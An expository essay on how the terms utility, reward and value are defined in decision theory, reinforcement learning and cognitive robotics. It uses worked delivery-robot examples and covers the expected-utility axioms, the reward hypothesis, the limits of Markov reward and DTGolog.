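# Utility Theory as a Specification of Goals for Robots, and Its Use in Cognitive Robotics

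## Utility, reward and value: what the words mean in theory and in cognitive robotics

Utility theory is the part of decision theory that represents an agent's preferences with numbers. Each possible outcome gets a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers, and the theory recommends the action whose outcomes have the highest average number, weighted by probability. Economists and mathematicians developed the theory for people choosing among lotteries, investments and insurance policies. Roboticists adopted it because a robot needs an explicit statement of what it should achieve, and a program can easily compare numbers.

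An office delivery robot must deliver parcels, avoid people and keep its battery charged, and these duties conflict. The quickest route to a desk may lead through a crowd, and time spent charging delays deliveries. A utility function settles such conflicts in advance by fixing how much delay is worth accepting to avoid a given risk of collision. It remains an open question whether a designer can write such a function for a real robot, or whether a robot can learn one. The literature on this question is also confusing, because different works use the words utility, reward and value for a person's preferences, a signal in a training program, or a robot's prediction about its own future.

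### Two branches of cognitive robotics

Cognitive robotics is research on robots that know, reason and learn, not on motors, grippers and low-level control. Two communities with rather little in common use the name.

Logicians were the first to use the term "cognitive robotics". *Cognitive Robotics* (Levesque and Lakemeyer, 2007) traces it to a 1993 lecture by the computer scientist Ray Reiter, and describes the field as the study of how an autonomous robot should represent and reason about a changing world that it knows only in part. Such a robot stores logical sentences about the world and the effects of its own actions. Putting a parcel on a desk is an action with preconditions (the robot holds the parcel) and effects (the parcel is on the desk). Looking down a corridor is a sensing action, which changes what the robot knows but not the world. The effects of an action can also be probabilistic.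 In one of the paper's examples, an attempt to pick something up succeeds with probability 0.95. Classical planning means finding a sequence of actions that the robot can legally carry out and that makes a goal formula, such as "the parcel is on desk 12", true.

A goal formula is either true or false at the end of a plan. If a short crowded corridor and a long empty one both lead to desk 12, a plan using either corridor satisfies the formula, which gives no reason to prefer one plan to the other, whereas a utility function would.

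The other branch builds robots that develop through experience. *Utility Theory based Cognitive Modeling in the Application of Robotics* (Yang, 2023), a survey later revised to include work up to 2025, describes its subject as the mechanisms and architectures with which embodied machines keep acquiring skills and knowledge over a lifetime. In a 2007 survey of artificial cognitive systems, Vernon, Metta and Sandini distinguish cognitivist systems, which manipulate symbols, from emergent systems, whose abilities grow out of networks or dynamics in contact with the world. According to *A Perspective on Lifelong Open-Ended Learning Autonomy for Robotics through Cognitive Architectures* (Romero, Bellas and Duro, 2023), symbolic systems plan and reason well, but their designers must supply a great deal of knowledge about the domain, and the symbols connect poorly to sensor data. Emergent systems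 avoid these problems, but they take a long time to train and their knowledge can't be read off as rules. Hybrid systems put symbols on top of learned networks and still need much adjustment by hand.

Most of the confusion over terms comes from developmental robotics, whose practitioners want open-ended learning, in which the robot finds its own goals in surroundings its designers did not know in advance. A designer who has never seen a building cannot assign a number to each place in it. Utility then becomes something the robot has to discover, which differs from the word's meaning in decision theory.

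### Utility and expected utility in decision theory

A utility function gives each outcome a number, so that preferred outcomes get higher numbers. The expected utility of an action is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability:

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) · u(o)

Here *a* is an action, *o* ranges over the possible outcomes, P(o | a) is the probability of an outcome given the action, and u(o) is the utility of that outcome. The best action is the one with the highest expected utility.

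Suppose the delivery robot can take a short corridor or a long one. In the short corridor, it has a 0.9 probability of arriving quickly, which has utility 10, and a 0.1 probability of bumping into someone, which has utility −20. The expected utility is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−20) = 7. The long corridor leads to a slower but certain delivery with utility 6, so the robot should take the short one. If the owner decides that a collision is worse than that and lowers its utility to −40, the expected utility of the short corridor falls to 9 − 4 = 5. The robot should then take the long corridor, although neither the building nor the robot's skill has changed. A small error in the probabilities can also change the choice. With the utility of a collision back at −20, a collision probability of 0.14 instead of 0.1 lowers the short corridor's expected utility to 5.8, which is below the long corridor's 6.

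The theory's axioms justify this averaging but do not fix the zero point or the unit of the utility scale. *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems*, a paper on how a program should question a person to learn their preferences, uses this freedom to scale all utilities to between 0 and 1. If −20 becomes 0 and 10 becomes 1, the certain 6 becomes about 0.87 and the short corridor's average becomes 0.9, so the robot makes the same choice as before.

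In the same paper, the utilities belong to a person, and the robot only acts on them. The program may be unsure of the person's utility function, in which case it holds a probability distribution over the candidates. Because expected utility is linear in the utilities, only their averages matter for an immediate choice. A designer who thinks the owner is equally likely to assign a collision −20 or −40 can use −30, and the two corridors then tie at 6. Asking the owner one more question would break the tie.

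### Reward, discounting and value functions in reinforcement learning

Choosing a corridor is a single decision, but a working robot makes thousands, each of which affects the next. The usual model for such a sequence is the Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards. The next state depends only on the present state and action. For the delivery robot, a state might record its position, its battery charge and the parcels on board. A transition probability might be the chance that a command to move forward takes the robot one metre further. A policy is a rule that gives an action for each state.

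Reward is the number that a learning agent receives at each step, and training tries to make the total large over time. The designer usually chooses it, for instance 10 for docking at the charger and 0 for everything else, or −1 for each second that passes. Because a robot may run indefinitely, reinforcement learning (learning from reward by trial and error) commonly discounts: a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 shrinks rewards according to how far off they are. With rewards r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on at successive steps, the discounted total is

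r₁ + γ·r₂ + γ²·r₃ + …

A value function estimates the expected value of that total from a given state, assuming the robot follows a particular policy. Suppose the robot receives a reward of 10 on reaching the charger, the discount factor is 0.9 and the policy is to drive straight there. One step away, the value is 10. Two steps away it is 0.9 × 10 = 9, and three steps away it is 0.9 × 9 = 8.1. (Some authors discount the first reward as well, which would make the last figure 7.29 but would not change the robot's choices.) If the policy added a two-step detour from that third position, its value would be only about 6.6. Each state's value can be calculated from the value of the state that follows it. Learning algorithms use this relationship to adjust the estimate for a state towards the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for the next state.

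The simplest way to relate reward to utility is to equate overall utility with the sum of momentary rewards, as the tutorial slide *Acting under uncertainty* does. On this view, the outcome that has utility is the robot's whole history, and reinforcement learning is utility theory applied to long sequences of choices.

*Non-Traditional Objective Functions for MDPs* distinguishes reward from utility in a different way. It treats accumulated reward as wealth, and the decision maker's utility as a function of that wealth, which need not be proportional to it. This distinction can change what a robot should do. Suppose an office robot earns a reward of 1 for each parcel it delivers. One policy delivers 16 parcels every day. Another delivers 36 on half of all days and none on the rest, because the robot sometimes strands itself with a flat battery. The expected daily reward is 18 for the risky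 policy and 16 for the safe one, so an agent that maximises expected reward chooses the risky policy. But if the office's utility is the square root of the number of parcels delivered each day, the risky policy has an expected utility of 3 and the safe one 4. The paper mentions oil spills and spacecraft as settings where planners face decisions of this sort, with high stakes and only one attempt.

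People's attitude to risk also affects attempts to learn their wishes by watching them. Lazzati and Metelli (2024), in *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes*, point out that most methods of inverse reinforcement learning, which infer a reward from observed behaviour, assume that the person is indifferent to risk, although people often are not. Their model of behaviour represents attitude to risk separately, with a utility function, so in their vocabulary learning a person's reward is different from learning their utility.

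### Utility as something the robot finds

Researchers at the University of A Coruña in Spain use the words in another way, and Yang's survey takes its definition of utility from them. Their robots run on a cognitive architecture, a general scheme for a robot's memory, motivation and learning, called the epistemic Multilevel Darwinist Brain. Romero, Piater and colleagues (2022), in *ANN-based Representation Learning in a Lifelong Open-ended Learning Cognitive Architecture*, define its parts one after another. A drive reflects how far the system is from satisfying an internal need. A goal is a point or region among the robot's possible perceptions that, when the robot reaches it, lowers at least one drive. Such points "provide utility". A utility model belongs to one goal and gives the expected utility û of a perceptual point S:

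û = UM(S)

They describe û as the probability of reaching the goal from S, modulated by the utility achieved there. A separate world model predicts the next perception from the current one and an action. The robot runs the world model on its candidate actions, scores each predicted perception with the utility model and carries out the action with the highest score. At a junction, the delivery robot would predict the views after turning left and right, and take the turn whose predicted view scores higher.

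Yang gives nearly the same list. A goal is a perceptual state P(t), the robot's sensor readings at time *t*, in which it obtains utility. Utility is the benefit of achieving a goal that satisfies some need; the interaction with the environment determines it, the robot does not know it beforehand, and in reinforcement learning, Yang adds, the traditional name for it is reward. Expected utility is the probability of obtaining utility from a given perceptual state, scaled by the amount. A utility model is any function that supplies the expected utility for points in the state space. A value function is a specific utility model, one that does so for any perceptual state:

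e_u(t+1) = VF(P(t+1))

"Utility" here means roughly what reinforcement learning calls reward, and "expected utility" roughly what it calls value. If the only reward is 10 at the charger and the discount factor is 1, the value of a state is 10 times the probability of ever arriving. This equals the Coruña group's expected utility if "modulated" means multiplied, which is the natural reading, though their paper gives no formula. With a discount factor below 1, the two differ, because value then falls with delay as well as with the risk of never arriving. At a discount factor of 0.9, a state from which the robot will certainly dock in three steps has a value of 8.1, which is also the expected utility of a state from which it docks with probability 0.81.

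The terms for delay and chance also get mixed up in print. In *Emotional Memory and Adaptive Personalities*, Francis, Mehta and Ram (2009) describe a rational agent as one that maximises its reward by choosing the action with the highest expected utility, which they explain as the sum of the rewards "discounted by the probabilities of their occurrence". They mean the ordinary probability-weighted sum, but a reader from reinforcement learning will take "discounted" to refer to time. The difference matters to an office expecting parcels, which may arrive late or not at all.

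Usage varies even within the Coruña group. *Introducing Separable Utility Regions in a Motivational Engine for Cognitive Developmental Robotics* (Prieto, Romero and colleagues, 2019) treats value functions as the standard type of utility model and offers a simpler type tied to a single sensor. *Utility Model Re-description within a Motivational System for Cognitive Robotics* (Romero, Bellas and colleagues, 2018) reserves "value function" for the precise neural-network models that a robot trains after rougher ones have helped it reach its goals more often. *Simplifying the Creation and Management of Utility Models in Continuous Domains* (Romero, Prieto and colleagues, 2019) calls the rougher models "utility functions", a term decision theorists use for preferences. Outside the group, "utility model" can have the older sense. In *Utility functions for human-robot interaction* (2022), theorists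 set conditions for the utility-based model that governs a robot's actions, and the model includes the robot's responsibility for the state of affairs.

Yang also uses "utility" in more than one sense. In the survey's summary of decision theory, utility functions map states of the world to an agent's level of happiness. The passage on Maslow's hierarchy of needs gives "utilities" in parentheses as another word for needs. The end of the account of value systems describes utility as the capacity of an action or strategy to satisfy desires, and a few pages later the list of definitions equates utility with reward. The same list puts innate value, need, motivation and drive in a single entry, whereas the Coruña group distinguishes the need, a state that the robot seeks to achieve or maintain, from the drive, which measures how far the robot is from that state.

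### Value as a mark of importance

In work on value systems, "value" has yet another meaning, which comes from neuroscience. Friston, Tononi and colleagues (1994), in *Value-dependent selection in the brain*, start from an organism's ability to sense whether its behaviour is adaptive. If certain neural structures register this, their activity can strengthen the connections underlying the behaviour and so make it more likely. For them, innate value is the response of such structures to cues that mattered in evolution. In Sporns (2001), *Plasticity in value systems and its role in adaptive behavior*, salient events likewise trigger value systems, which then modulate how readily connections change.

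A value system of this type need not compare outcomes. When the delivery robot bumps into someone, the collision triggers a signal that changes the link between the camera image and the command to drive on. The robot behaves differently next time, although its controller contains no number for a collision that could be compared with a number for a late parcel.

Merrick (2010), in *A Comparative Study of Value Systems for Self-Motivated Exploration and Learning*, connects this idea to reinforcement learning, and her paper shows exactly where it fits. She defines a value system as a subsystem that mediates the salience of stimuli on the robot's behalf. Her Lego robot learned by Q-learning, a method that keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the discounted future reward for each state *s* and action *a*, and corrects it after every step:

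Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + β · (r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a))

The learning rate β sets the size of the correction, s′ is the new state, and the maximum is taken over the actions a′ available there. In Merrick's version, the output of the value system replaces the reward *r*, and Q holds the learned values. Her robot's controller therefore has a value system that produces rewards and a separate value function that estimates their future total.

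The reward signal also changes over time. In Merrick's model of novelty, a stimulus becomes less motivating as the robot keeps meeting it and regains its effect while the robot is elsewhere. A corridor that brought a high reward on Monday morning may bring almost none by noon, even though people in the office want parcels carried along it just as much.

| Term | Decision theory | Reinforcement learning | A Coruña group (and Yang's definitions) | Value-system research |
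|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utility | Number for an outcome, expressing preference | Sum of rewards, or a function of that sum | What the robot obtains at a goal; unknown beforehand | Not a basic term |
| Expected utility | Probability-weighted sum of the utilities of an action's outcomes | Expected total reward, where utility means the sum | Chance of reaching a goal from a perceptual state, scaled by the utility there | Not a basic term |
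| Reward | Not a basic term | Number received at each step | Yang's synonym for utility | In Merrick's robot, the output of the value system |
| Value | Often the expected utility of an option | Expected future reward from a state, usually discounted | Value function: one kind of utility model | Importance of a sensed event for learning |

### Confusions that follow from a shared name

Suppose the delivery robot keeps avoiding the corridor past the kitchen, and a technician finds that its controller gives the corridor a low "utility". What the technician should do depends on what "utility" means here. If the number records the owner's preferences, the robot is behaving as the owner asked, and only the owner can say whether the number should change. If it is a reward, it was chosen to train the robot, and the technician should check whether it trains the behaviour the owner wants. If it is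 a learned estimate, it may be wrong, perhaps because the robot has passed the kitchen only twice and met a crowd both times, and more visits would correct it.

Utilities and rewards also differ in how adding a constant affects decisions. Adding 2 to every outcome's utility doesn't change the choice between the corridors, but adding 2 to every step's reward can change which behavior is best. Suppose a robot receives 10 for docking at its charger, which ends the task, and 0 for every other step, with a discount factor of 0.9. From three steps away, driving to the charger is worth 8.1 and never docking is worth 0. After the addition, docking is worth about 13.5, but driving around forever earns 2 at every step, for a discounted total of 20, so the robot does best by never docking. A designer who treats reward as a decision theorist's utility would expect the addition to be harmless.

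Yang's definition of an episode conflates measured reward with estimated utility. An episode, the record of one round of interaction, contains the perceptual state, the action, the next perceptual state and the *expected* utility of that next state. In reinforcement learning, the last item is usually the reward actually received. A learner that kept only Yang's records would have no measurements with which to correct its expectations, though a working system would presumably also store the utility obtained at goals.

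Utility, reward and value can be kept separate. In *The Autonomy-Alignment Problem in Open-Ended Learning Robots* (2024), a goal inherits its utility from a desire, and the robot may then derive a pseudo-reward between 0 and 1 from that utility to train the skill. The utility measures how much the goal matters, the pseudo-reward helps the robot learn to reach it, and any estimate the learner forms along the way is distinct from both.

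The most serious mismatch concerns losses. In decision theory, a collision enters the sum with its own negative number, and changing that number from −20 to −40 reversed the robot's choice of corridor. The Coruña group defines expected utility as the chance of reaching one goal multiplied by what the robot obtains there, so a failed attempt contributes nothing. For the goal of quick delivery, the short corridor scores 0.9 × 10 = 9 whether a collision is a nuisance or an injury. Their architecture can hold a second drive for keeping clear of people, with its own goals and utility models, but something outside those models then has to weigh the two drives against each other. In decision theory, the utility function does that weighing. The phrase "the robot maximises expected utility" in a paper from this tradition therefore does not necessarily mean that the harm from a collision has been counted.

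Decision theory assigns utility to outcomes, which may include facts that the robot never observes, whereas the Coruña group and Yang assign expected utility to perceptual states. An online essay, *The Domain of Your Utility Function*, calls a utility function perception-determined if it depends only on the signals that a mind receives. Pleasure minus pain is one example, but the number of living humans is not. The essay also sets out an argument for such functions, on the grounds that an agent's state of mind screens off the outside world from its decisions, so the agent can only choose between anticipated experiences. But a robot that has to decide on the basis of its readings can still use them as evidence about the parcel and the battery, and its utility function can be about those things. If utility is assigned to the battery gauge's reading, a robot whose gauge sticks at "full" has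 nothing to gain from going to the charger.

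## The argument that consistent goals can be written as a utility function

The corridor example assumed that parcels and bruises can be measured on one scale, though a designer might object that nobody weighs them that way. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, the founders of game theory, addressed this objection in the 1940s by starting from people's comparisons instead of numbers. They proved that if a person's comparisons of risky options satisfy four consistency axioms, then utilities that match those comparisons exist, even if the person has never thought of them. This theorem is the strongest theoretical argument for giving a robot a utility function.

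### Four axioms and a theorem

The robot's owner compares lotteries, which are lists of outcomes with a probability for each, such as a 0.9 chance of a quick delivery and a 0.1 chance of a collision. An outcome that is sure to happen also counts as a lottery. The notation A ≽ B means that the owner likes lottery A at least as much as lottery B.

Completeness requires that for any two lotteries A and B, A ≽ B or B ≽ A, or both if the owner is indifferent. The owner must have a view on whether a parcel that comes an hour late is worse than a one-in-fifty chance of bumping into a visitor, and can't answer that the two are incomparable. Decision theorists have doubted this axiom from the start. *Constructive Decision Theory* (2009) notes that a comparison may stay unresolved because the options are obscure or because working out the answer takes too long, and both reasons apply to a busy office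 manager.

Transitivity requires that if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C. An owner who prefers the short corridor to the long one, and the long one to the lift, must prefer the short corridor to the lift.

Under continuity, if A ≽ B ≽ C, there is some probability p at which the owner is indifferent between B for certain and a lottery that gives A with probability p and C otherwise. If A is a quick delivery, B a slow one and C a collision, the owner must be willing to accept some small enough chance of a collision to save time. An owner who puts safety before speed whatever the odds violates continuity. Wahde (2007), in *Utility and rational decision-making*, a chapter of lecture notes that applies the theory to robots, tests the axiom with winning two dollars, winning one dollar and being killed. People accept some risk of death when they drive to save time, though accepting any such risk for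 an extra dollar seems absurd.

Independence requires that A ≽ B exactly when pA + (1−p)C ≽ pB + (1−p)C, for every lottery C and every probability p strictly between 0 and 1. Suppose a fire door is locked half the time, and when it is locked the robot returns to its dock whichever corridor it had planned to use. An owner who prefers the short corridor when the door is open must also prefer the short-corridor plan before anyone has checked the door.

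Ordinary engineering requirements can violate independence. Take the rule "deliver as fast as possible, but keep the chance of a collision at or below 5 percent". When the door is open, the short corridor carries a 10 percent chance of a collision, so the rule selects the long one. Before anyone has checked the door, the chance on the short route is only 5 percent, because half the time the door is closed and the robot never sets out. The rule then selects the short corridor. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) constructs a similar reversal for tasks that maximise one reward subject to a limit on another. In the office case, the axiom seems more sensible than the rule, since a person standing in the short corridor when the robot arrives faces the same 10 percent risk whether the route was chosen before or after the door was checked.

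Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem is that preferences obey all four axioms if and only if there is a function u such that

A ≽ B exactly when u(A) ≥ u(B), and u(A) = Σ pᵢ · u(oᵢ)

where the oᵢ are the outcomes in lottery A and the pᵢ their probabilities. The function is unique up to scale and zero point: any other function that does the job has the form αu + β, with α positive.

Continuity lets the designer assign a number to each outcome. The best outcome gets utility 1, the worst gets 0, and anything in between gets its break-even probability. On the rescaled corridor numbers, a slow delivery has utility 0.87 because the owner is indifferent between it and a lottery with an 87 percent chance of a quick delivery and a 13 percent chance of a collision. This number need not measure how strongly the owner feels about a slow delivery. Independence lets the designer replace every outcome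 in a lottery with its equivalent mixture of best and worst, which reduces the lottery to a single probability of the best outcome. The designer can then compare two lotteries by comparing these probabilities.

### Money pumps and the doubt about completeness

The theorem applies only if the axioms hold, and a robot's owner could reject them. The usual argument for accepting them is that violating them can lead to losses. Suppose a robot's program ranks charging bay 1 above bay 2, bay 2 above bay 3, and bay 3 above bay 1, and will spend 1 percent of a full charge to move to a bay it ranks higher. Starting in bay 1, the robot moves to bay 3, then to bay 2, then back to bay 1, and ends up where it began with 3 percent less charge. This is a money pump, which *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty* (2013) defines as paying a fee and ending up in an earlier decision position. It can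 happen without anyone exploiting the robot, since a scheduler that keeps reconsidering the choice would drain the battery in about thirty rounds.

The philosopher Johan Gustafsson published money-pump arguments for all four axioms in 2022. Some writers on AI safety had already made a stronger claim, citing "coherence theorems" by which any agent that doesn't maximise expected utility is liable to choose a strategy that is worse in some respect it cares about and better in none. Elliott Thornley reviewed the cited results in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) and found that none of them establishes this. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem does not concern losses. Dutch book arguments, which concern bets that lose money for certain, constrain an agent's probabilities but not its preferences. The complete class theorem does concern losses, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences.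 Gustafsson's arguments for the other three axioms also assume completeness, so the case for all four depends heavily on whether an agent with incomplete preferences can still avoid losses.

The pump for completeness comes from the philosopher Ruth Chang. In the office example, the robot has a parcel for a director who is in a meeting. Outcome A is delivery at 10:00, A− is delivery at 10:05, and B is leaving the meeting undisturbed. The owner prefers A to A− but can't rank either against B. This differs from indifference, because an owner who was indifferent between A and B would prefer B to A−. The robot plans on A. A scheduler proposes B, and since the owner doesn't prefer A to B, the robot may agree. The scheduler then proposes A−, and the robot may agree again, ending up with A− when it could have had A.

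Thornley answers that the robot may agree but doesn't have to. It can follow a policy of never choosing an option strictly worse than one it has already turned down. Having passed up A, it refuses A− and leaves the meeting alone. The owner doesn't prefer A− to B, so the refusal goes against none of the owner's preferences. Thornley shows that this works in general, provided that strict preferences are transitive and that the agent knows all the coming offers and can reason backwards from them. In a working office, the robot will rarely know all the coming offers. If it passes up A and the meeting is then cancelled, only late delivery and no delivery remain, and the policy forbids both because they are worse than A. Thornley would blame the robot's ignorance rather than the preferences. That is a fair philosophical defence, but it gives the director little practical help.

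In a comment on the essay, Rohin Shah offered a small coherence theorem: if an agent has a fixed price for every switch between situations, and never loses money by switching away from a situation and eventually back to it, then its preferences can't be cyclic. Thornley accepted the proof but noted that it rules out cyclic preferences without producing a utility function. The theorem also assumes completeness, as Shah had said, because the agent must have a fixed price for every switch.

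John Wentworth and David Lorell gave a more ambitious reply in *Why Not Subagents?*, where they treat an agent with incomplete preferences as a committee whose members each have a veto. In their example, two friends share a pizza and swap it for another only if both agree. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but one likes anchovy more than either and the other likes it less than either. So they refuse to swap mushroom for anchovy, or anchovy for pepperoni. Now suppose they first sign a contract in which each gives up one veto with a certain probability. With the right probabilities, they end up with anchovy as often as before, but with pepperoni more often and mushroom less often. Both are better off, and the pair now acts like a single agent with complete preferences. Wentworth and Lorell call the argument intuitive, not rigorous, and admit it is odd that the friends look ahead when they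 sign but not when they trade.

Thornley replied that this shows the drawback of one rule, a short-sighted veto. Sami Petersen then proved, in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, that agents with preferential gaps can avoid dominated strategies if they choose whole plans. Wentworth objected that such an agent picks a plan at the start and then behaves as if its preferences were complete. Petersen answered that the same agent might pick the other option if it faced the same choice again, so a complete ranking can't be inferred from its behaviour. The threat of loss is therefore a good reason to avoid cyclic preferences, but a weak reason to fill every preferential gap.

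Gaps in preferences still cause problems. A robot that must remember what it has turned down can't decide from its present options alone, as dynamic programming, the standard way of computing plans, requires. Gaps also make it harder to choose under risk. Suppose one plan gives A on heads and B on tails, while another gives B on heads and A on tails and saves a little battery charge either way. The second plan offers the same chances of slightly better outcomes, but whichever way the coin lands, the owner can't rank the two plans' results. In *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* (2025), Gustafsson and Tomi Francis argue that the second plan is obligatory, rejecting a principle that permits either. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) proves that, when preferences over a rich enough set of outcomes have gaps, independence conflicts with the very mild principle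 that nobody should prefer one lottery to another unless some outcome of the first is better than some outcome of the second.

### From outcomes to rewards over time

A learning robot receives a numerical reward at each step of a trip, rather than one at the end. Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, proposed the reward hypothesis, which is that everything we mean by goals and purposes can still be "well thought of" as maximising the expected sum of a single number received over time.

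Bowling and colleagues set out to find what a goal must be like for this to hold. They take a goal to be a preference relation over lotteries whose outcomes are finite histories, that is, sequences of observations and actions. If it obeys the four axioms, every history h has a utility u(h), and the reward for a step t taken after h can be the change in utility:

r(t; h) = u(h followed by t) − u(h)

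Added up, these rewards give the utility of the whole history, taking the empty history as zero, so the hypothesis holds almost trivially. But whoever issues the rewards must remember everything that has happened. Reinforcement learning normally uses a Markov reward, which depends only on the latest step, and for that Bowling and colleagues need a fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference. In terms of utilities, it comes to

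u(t then A) − u(t then B) = γ(t) · (u(A) − u(B))

Here t is a single step, such as a minute's wait at the lift. A and B are lotteries over what follows, and γ(t) is between 0 and 1. Putting the wait first may weaken the owner's preference for a good afternoon over a bad one, but can't reverse it. If γ(t) is 1 and both afternoons are equally likely, the owner shouldn't care which of them begins with the wait.

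The five axioms hold if and only if there are rewards and discounts such that u(t then h) = r(t) + γ(t) · u(h), which is the step-by-step relationship that learning algorithms use. The discount may differ from step to step, so a designer who sets it to 0.9 throughout has assumed more than the axioms. The rewards are unique up to multiplication by a positive constant. Adding a constant to them can change the preferences, which is why adding 2 to every reward kept the robot away from its charger.

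The preferences may be the designer's, and Bowling and colleagues extend the result to a designer who observes things the robot does not. The robot then can't compute the reward from its own sensor readings, so the reward must come from outside.

*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) warns that writing down a reward rules out goals that cannot be compared with one another. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) accepts the theorem but argues that open-ended evolution is goal-directed in a different sense from the one the hypothesis was meant to capture. That matters for developmental robotics, where nobody has ranked the goals beforehand.

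### A task that no Markov reward expresses

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) have a designer define a task by sorting the robot's policies into acceptable and unacceptable ones. A reward function expresses the task if every acceptable policy has a higher value in the start state than every unacceptable one. They also study a stricter version, in which all acceptable policies must be equally good, as well as rankings of policies and of trajectories. They prove that no Markov reward function can express certain tasks in certain environments. In one example, a robot on a grid may move in any direction but must never change it.

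An office version needs only two corridors. The robot goes back and forth between north and south, and in each it keeps to the left or to the right. People can get out of its way if it is consistent, so left in both is acceptable, and so is right in both. Mixing sides is not. The state records only which corridor the robot is in. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a start in the north, the value of a policy is

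V = (r_north + 0.9 · r_south) / (1 − 0.81)

where r_north and r_south are the rewards for the sides it uses. Add the values of the two consistent policies, and each of the four possible rewards appears once. Add the values of the two mixed policies, and the same four rewards appear with the same weights. The two sums are equal whatever the designer chooses, so the consistent policies can't both be worth more than both mixed ones.

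| Side in north, side in south | Acceptable | Value if each left earns 1 | Value if matching the previous corridor earns 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left, left | Yes | 10 | 9 |
| Right, right | Yes | 0 | 9 |
| Left, right | No | 5.3 | 0 |
| Right, left | No | 4.7 | 0 |

This is not a problem for a designer who needs just one acceptable behaviour. Rewarding left makes left-left the best policy, and *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) points out that any chosen policy of this simple kind can be made the best one by giving a reward of +1 for following it and −1 for departing from it. But it becomes a problem when circumstances change. If boxes block the left side of the south corridor, the robot trained to keep left will mix sides, which earns 5.3, instead of keeping right throughout, which earns 0.

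Such tasks also arise outside contrived cases. For each setting they tried, Abel and colleagues sampled 200 random sets of acceptable policies in environments with a few states and actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets were inexpressible, and the share grew as the acceptable policies became less alike.

The failure doesn't contradict Bowling and colleagues' theorem, because the corridor task violates the fifth axiom. The better turn in the south is the one that matches the turn taken in the north. The earlier turn can therefore reverse the later preference, which no γ(t) between 0 and 1 can do.

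### What memory costs

The standard reply is that the state contained too little information. Suppose the state also records which side the robot used in the previous corridor, and the reward is 1 whenever the present side matches it. The last column of the table shows that both consistent policies are then worth 9 and both mixed ones 0. The reward is Markov again because the state now includes the relevant history.

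Remembering which side the robot used in one corridor doubles the number of states. If the task depends on the sides used in the last twenty corridors, the number of states is multiplied by 2²⁰, about a million, and a robot that learns from experience has to visit a substantial fraction of them. For this reason, Abel and colleagues doubt that rewards based on full histories are a reasonable target for learning.

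A reward machine is a small automaton that tracks events, such as "parcel collected" or "door passed", and reduces the history to be stored to the part that affects the reward. A learning algorithm then works on pairs of environment state and machine state. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025) uses this construction so that standard learning algorithms can handle tasks that never end. Ordinary reward machines can't represent noisy rewards, a limitation that *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) aims to fix. They also can't count without a fixed upper limit, as Donnelly, Ferrando and Belardinelli (2025) note in *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language*. For example, they can't represent "Bring back as many empty boxes as you have delivered parcels" unless someone caps the number of parcels.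 Donnelly and colleagues use a more expressive language with its own memory instead.

Someone still has to know which part of the past matters. The reward function must also suit the environment. Abel and colleagues prove that a reward function may exist for a task in each of several environments even though no single one expresses the task in all of them. A manufacturer that ships one reward function to every office therefore can't count on it to express the same task in each.

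Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, compare a reward function to a sentence. A reward of 7 means nothing by itself, and gets its meaning from the preferences over behaviour that it induces. They list alternatives that express more than Markov reward, among them average reward, constraints and temporal logic, and they leave open which axioms goals in general should obey. (Their informal restatement of the 2021 result has an inexpressible task in every finite environment, which is too strong. In an environment with one state and two actions, rewards can single out any set of acceptable actions.)

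### Whether the function exists and whether anyone can write it

A theorem shows that a utility function exists for any owner whose preferences obey the axioms. The disputes above are about whether the preferences of owners or robots must obey them. The theorem offers little support for the separate claim that a designer can write the function down, because it derives the function from preferences the owner already has between every pair of lotteries. A designer usually wants the function to supply those preferences.

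The obvious way to elicit the utilities is to ask break-even questions, one for each outcome besides the best and the worst. But a robot delivering ten parcels could face far too many outcomes for its owner to answer them all. If each parcel may arrive on time, late or not at all, and the robot may finish with any of ten battery levels and with or without a collision, there are 3¹⁰ × 10 × 2 outcomes, or about 1.2 million. The designer therefore has to assume some structure, for instance that the utilities of separate parcels add up. The four axioms don't guarantee this, and it would be false for an office that needs both halves of a contract, sent as separate parcels, on the same morning.

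Algorithms don't remove the difficulty. Bowling and colleagues have an efficient algorithm that builds rewards from preferences, but it must be given those preferences. Abel and colleagues can test in polynomial time whether a reward function exists for a task and, if so, construct it. Their method assumes a finite environment that the designer knows completely and a task already stated as preferences over policies or trajectories. In notes for people about to program robots, Wahde holds that the principle of maximising utility is valid however many behaviours a robot has, but that assigning the utility functions by hand becomes unmanageable once there are more than a few.

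## Robots whose designers wrote the utility function

A designer who can't write a utility function for everything a robot might do can still write one for a few of its decisions. Engineers who work this way argue that a written function lets the owner see which trade-offs the robot is making and lets a program compute the best action. The mail robot, the self-charging robots and the simulated rescue teams described below support that argument to different degrees.

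### DTGolog: a program with some choices left open

*Decision-Theoretic, High-level Agent Programming in the Situation Calculus* (Boutilier, Reiter and colleagues, 2000) presented DTGolog, a robot programming language that combines ordinary instructions with planning by expected utility. It extends Golog, a language based on the logic of preconditions and effects that Levesque and Lakemeyer describe. The programmer writes the parts of the task that are easy to write and leaves the other decisions open. In mail delivery, the steps for one recipient are obvious (pick up the items, drive to the office, hand them over and return), but the best order of recipients is not, because people may be out and their deadlines differ. The program therefore repeats one instruction, to deliver to someone who has mail and has not yet had a delivery attempt, and leaves only the choice of person open.

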